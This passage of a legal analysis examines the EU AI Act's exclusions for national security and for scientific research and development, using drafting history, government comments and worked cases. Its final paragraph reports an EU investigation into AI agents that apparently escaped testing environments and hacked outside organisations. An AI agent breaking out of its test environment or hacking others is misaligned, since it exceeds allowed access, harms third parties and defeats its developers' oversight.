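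The Court then ruled that governments could not require companies to pass everyone's data to the intelligence agencies. They could, however, require companies to store everyone's data for a limited period, subject to independent review, if the country faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable.

Article 2(3) makes no such distinction between the state and private companies. Under the Council's text, a company that analyses data for an intelligence service is exempt along with the service. Verfassungsblog argues that the nearly identical clause in the final Act therefore conflicts with the Court's case law. Vogiatzoglou considers that case law part of the EU's primary law and so superior to the Act.

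The governments knew about the judgments but took them as a reason to write an explicit exclusion into the Act. In its comments on the *Artificial intelligence act*, Sweden wrote that Article 4(2) alone might not keep security measures outside an EU law, so the law needed a clear exclusion that also covered private companies. France reported that the Commission regarded national security as outside the Act by its nature. Several institutions nevertheless feared that the Court would disagree unless the exclusion was written into the text.

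Sweden has the better argument on the scope of the Act. The Court was interpreting an existing directive that regulated telecoms companies. It did not hold that every future EU law must cover companies that work for intelligence services, and legislators are generally free to leave a subject unregulated.

The critics have a stronger case about what the exclusion can achieve, because it removes only the duties in the AI Act. If a government ordered a telecoms company to run a model over its customers' location data to look for terrorists, the company would have no duties under the Act, but the limits from 2020 would still apply. Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that EU data protection law applies whenever private companies originally collected the data. On that view, the systems outside data protection law are mainly those that use no personal data or only data about people outside the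 EU.

### The clause in the Final Act

The negotiations with Parliament restored the word "exclusively". Article 2(3) of the Final Act excludes an AI system "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. The exclusion still covers both private and public bodies, and a separate sentence protects the member states' powers over national security. Recital 24 keeps the substance of the Council's recital -12a, so the five cases above have the same results.

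The word "exclusively" could matter when one organisation uses a system for several purposes. Some domestic security agencies also have police powers. If such an agency uses a single face-recognition system for both counter-espionage and ordinary criminal investigations, the Council's text exempts the counter-espionage work. Under the Final Act, one could argue that the Act covers both uses because the agency does not use the system exclusively for national security. But "in so far" suggests that the two uses should still be treated separately, and recital 24 still allows security bodies to use dual-purpose systems freely. Parliament therefore gained little beyond narrower wording and perhaps a stronger presumption against exemption in doubtful cases.

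The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, briefly discuss the exclusion. They adopt the Court's definition of national security and confirm that a provider must comply with the Act if it offers a system for both law enforcement and national security. This helps companies more than it helps people under surveillance, because the guidelines are not binding and cannot show what an agency is doing.

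ECNL still counted the blanket exemption for national security, including for remote biometric identification, among five fundamental flaws in its evaluation of the final Act, which Computer Weekly covered. In its earlier proposals, it had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to show that a product's official purpose may reveal little about its actual use. Pegasus was nominally for national security, but authorities allegedly also used it for law enforcement, and abuses followed in many countries.

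Article 2(3) does not require an agency to announce that it is relying on the exclusion or to justify this to a regulator. Outsiders may find out only through a leak, a parliamentary inquiry or a court case. Until a case reaches the Court of Justice, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the exclusion themselves, and according to Verfassungsblog, their approaches are likely to differ considerably between countries.

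## Scientific research and development

Like the exclusion for security uses, the research exclusion depends on purpose, but the Council wrote it as two paragraphs. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(7) exempts "any research and development activity regarding AI systems".

### Research tools and research on AI

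Article 2(6) excludes AI systems that are both developed and put to use solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory that builds and uses such a system has no duties under the Act for it. In its cover note to ministers, the Council described the exclusion more loosely, as applying to systems "used for the sole purpose of research and development", but a court would apply the stricter wording of the article.

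Article 2(7) excludes research and development on AI itself. The work does not have to be scientific, so company engineers qualify as well as academics. The exclusion usually changes little, because a provider's duties begin only when it places a system on the market or puts it into service. It matters more for the bans in Article 5, which also cover the use of a system. For example, a team studying how an AI system manipulates people has to run the system, and Article 2(7) allows this.

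The article sets no limits on this, but recital 12b, which explains both exclusions, adds several:

- If product-oriented research leads to an AI system that the provider markets or puts into service, that system must comply with the Act.
- The Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions still apply.
- Any other AI system that people use for research stays under the Act, unless it meets the conditions of Article 2(6).
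- Researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

An earlier draft put the limit on products in the article itself. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the first draft by the Czech presidency, protected research under Article 2(7) only if it did not "lead to or entail" placing a system on the market or putting it into service. A team seldom knows at the start whether its work will lead to a product, so the Act might have applied retroactively to research the team had thought exempt. The general approach instead exempts the research and regulates the product. Companies would still have had to consider the Act early, because a high-risk product needs documentation of its data and design, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

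### Four cases

If a university laboratory trains a model to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and uses it only for its own experiments, Article 2(6) exempts both the model and the shapes it predicts. If the laboratory later sells the model to a drug company, the Act would apply but impose few duties, because predicting protein shapes is not a high-risk use. If the laboratory planned to sell the model from the start, scientific research was not the sole purpose, and the laboratory would have to rely on Article 2(7), which covers building the model but not using it as a tool in biology.

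A sociologist who uses a chatbot to sort interview transcripts is not exempt, because the chatbot's maker developed it for general use and the research is not about AI. If the sociologist tested the chatbot for prejudice, Article 2(7) would exempt the tests, but not the maker's supply of the chatbot. Sorting transcripts is not high-risk, however, so the sociologist has almost no obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which include recommendations for researchers, their institutions and funders, are likely to be more useful in practice.

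If psychologists build a system to study whether facial expressions reveal boredom and try it on student volunteers, Article 2(6) exempts it. The Act's usual duty to tell people about the system does not apply either, although ethical standards and data protection law would normally require the psychologists to do so. If a company tries out a classroom product before selling it, Article 2(7) exempts the trial, but recital 12b preserves the rules on real-world testing, which apply only to high-risk systems. A tool that used students' expressions to help grade them would be high-risk, while one that told the teacher who looked bored might not be.

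The last case is a company that never sells its model but has its engineers use it to develop the next one. The Act can apply because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Article 2(6) does not exempt the model, because the company's purpose is commercial. Article 2(7) is best read as exempting the work on the next model but not the tool the engineers use for it. This reading reconciles the article's exemption for research and development on AI with recital 12b, under which most AI tools used for research remain covered. The question made little practical difference in 2022, because writing software was not a high-risk use and a provider could avoid the Council's requirements for general-purpose AI by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith.

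### Why governments wanted the exclusions

Recital 12b bases the research exclusion on the freedom of science, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Scientists would run fewer experiments if they had to put every high-risk prototype through a conformity assessment. The Act is also modelled on product safety law, and duties such as writing instructions for use make little sense when a system has no buyer.

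At least eight of the seventeen governments whose comments appear in the *Artificial intelligence act* compilation of November 2021 asked for clarity on research. Belgium believed research was already outside the Act and only wanted the text to make this explicit. The Council of the European Union's Slovenian progress report also presents the exclusion as a clarification. This view was only partly right, because a laboratory that built a system for its own use could be putting it into service.

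Governments disagreed more about the conditions research should meet. The Commission's recital 16 allowed research on manipulative AI if it followed ethical standards and did not use the system on people in ways that exposed them to harm. Czechia and Belgium wanted to delete that sentence and exclude research outright. Sweden wanted to exempt only legitimate research that met ethical standards, but thought it important to allow research even on systems that nobody would want to use. Recital 12b of the Council's position keeps the ethical standards but omits the condition about harm.

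Malta instead proposed letting developers explore any technology, including banned ones, but only in a controlled environment such as a regulatory sandbox, where a public authority supervises the work. A panel of experts could have refused a project. This would have protected participants better than a recital does, but it would also have given officials a veto over research.

Slovakia supported a clear exclusion but warned that developers constantly revise many AI systems, so research may not stop when a product goes on sale. The general approach does not specifically address this.

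### Objections and the rules on real-world testing

The Council did not define "scientific research". Liane Colonna, an associate professor of law at Stockholm University, wrote a paper asking whether the exemption could be used for regulatory arbitrage, or arranging activities so that lighter rules apply. According to Aalborg University's seminar announcement for the paper, *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Colonna argued that the proposal failed to account for how complex research has become, with several disciplines and many public and private bodies involved.

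If a university and a software company develop a diagnostic model together, the university for a publication and the company for a product, it is doubtful that the project's sole purpose is scientific. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on the similar wording in the final Act, adds the case of a system that its makers intended for practical use and later redirected entirely to research. It is unclear whether the sole purpose has to be scientific throughout development. The article also warns that too rigid a reading could hinder legitimate collaboration.

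Firms have a motive to exploit this uncertainty. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines "avoision", conduct that defeats a law's purpose without being unlawful, and treats the Act's scope as the first of three levels at which firms might practise it. The crudest method, launching a product and calling it a research preview, should fail under the Council's definitions, because supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity places it on the market even if it is free. Firms could more easily avoid the Act through long trials and in-house use.

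The Council addresses trials mainly in Articles 54a and 54b, which let providers test high-risk systems in the listed areas of use on real people before putting them on sale. The provider must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to object. In most areas, the provider must also register the test in an EU database. Qualified people must oversee the test, which can last up to 12 months, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

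Participants must give informed consent after learning the purpose of the test, its expected duration and any inconvenience. A legal representative consents for a child. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but neither the test nor its outcome may then have a negative effect on the person. Providers must report serious incidents and remain liable for damage.

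This answers much of the objection about people exposed to trials, but it does not protect people in trials of systems that are not high-risk. A plan is also approved if an understaffed authority does not respond to it. The rules also do not cover the psychologists' experiment if Article 2(6) exempts their system, in which case the students would have to rely on ethical review and data protection law.

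Article 2(7) also has a drafting problem. Read literally, it exempts research from the whole Act, including Articles 54a and 54b, and only a recital contradicts this. But under Article 3(48), real-world testing does not count as marketing a system or putting it into service "provided that all conditions" are met. A company that ignored the conditions might therefore be putting its system into service, and the Act's ordinary duties would then apply.

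### The exclusions in the Final Act

Article 2(8) of the final Act replaces Article 2(7) of the general approach and solves this problem. It exempts research, testing and development only before the system is placed on the market or put into service, and it expressly does not exempt real-world testing. Articles 60 and 61 keep most of the Council's testing rules but, as adopted in 2024, limit a test to six months, extendable by six more.

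Article 2(6) kept its number and most of its wording in the final Act. Both exclusions now cover AI models as well as systems, because the final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Recital 25, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces, says that the Act still covers other AI tools used for research and that research should comply with applicable EU law.

Article 5 of the Final Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. The company's classroom emotion-recognition trial would probably break this ban, while the psychologists could still rely on the research exemption in Article 2(6), so whether a project is "scientific" can decide whether it is legal.

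Publication is another difficulty. In 2021 Portugal warned that researchers who upload models to public repositories might become regulated providers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's duties could apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise, and a later position paper, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, focuses on the release of models and systems. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, and publishing it for anyone to use may count as doing either. A university that publishes a model without commercial activity has a better defence than a company, and most published systems would not be high-risk.

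The law still does not define scientific research. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, defines scientific research and development for its own purposes. Wyber (2026) overlooks this in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, which says that no EU instrument defines scientific research in its operative provisions. The Commission proposed a definition for the General Data Protection Regulation in November 2025, and Wyber expects that an agreed version could become a reference point for other EU laws.

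Companies and researchers have also asked the Commission for guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8). According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reposts a Commission statement, they are especially concerned about pre-clinical research and product development. Pre-clinical work, which comes before a drug is tried on people, illustrates the problem because it is laboratory science that a company pays for in the hope of a product.

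### AI used only by the company that built it

The most detailed analysis of in-house use is *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It calls the question open but concludes that the Act generally applies once a company starts using a system internally. The simplest argument is that "putting into service" includes a company's own use. The Act may also apply because staff in the EU use the system, or use output from a system that runs abroad. This matters for American developers, whose internal models may never be sold in Europe.

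Apollo Research reads Article 2(6) narrowly. It borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to suggest that scientific research takes place under controlled conditions, at laboratory scale, and does not aim at developing a product. A model built purely to study how neural networks work could qualify, but not one that helps build the company's next commercial model. The comparison with chemicals helps define the purpose of research but is less useful on scale, since it is hard to say what laboratory scale means for AI. The memorandum acknowledges that the Commission might accept very large projects as science.

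The argument is weaker for the duties on general-purpose models, because under the Final Act these apply when a model is placed on the market. Apollo Research relies on recital 97, under which a model can count as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system. But the same recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research assistant qualifies, though a regulator could answer that the assistant is essential if the company's next product depends on its work.

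Regulators may soon have to decide whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Under the Council's Article 2(7), the companies could have argued that all of this was research and development. Article 2(8) of the adopted Act gives them a narrower defence, which fails if the models were already in service inside the company. If they were not, an escape would probably not count as real-world testing, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.
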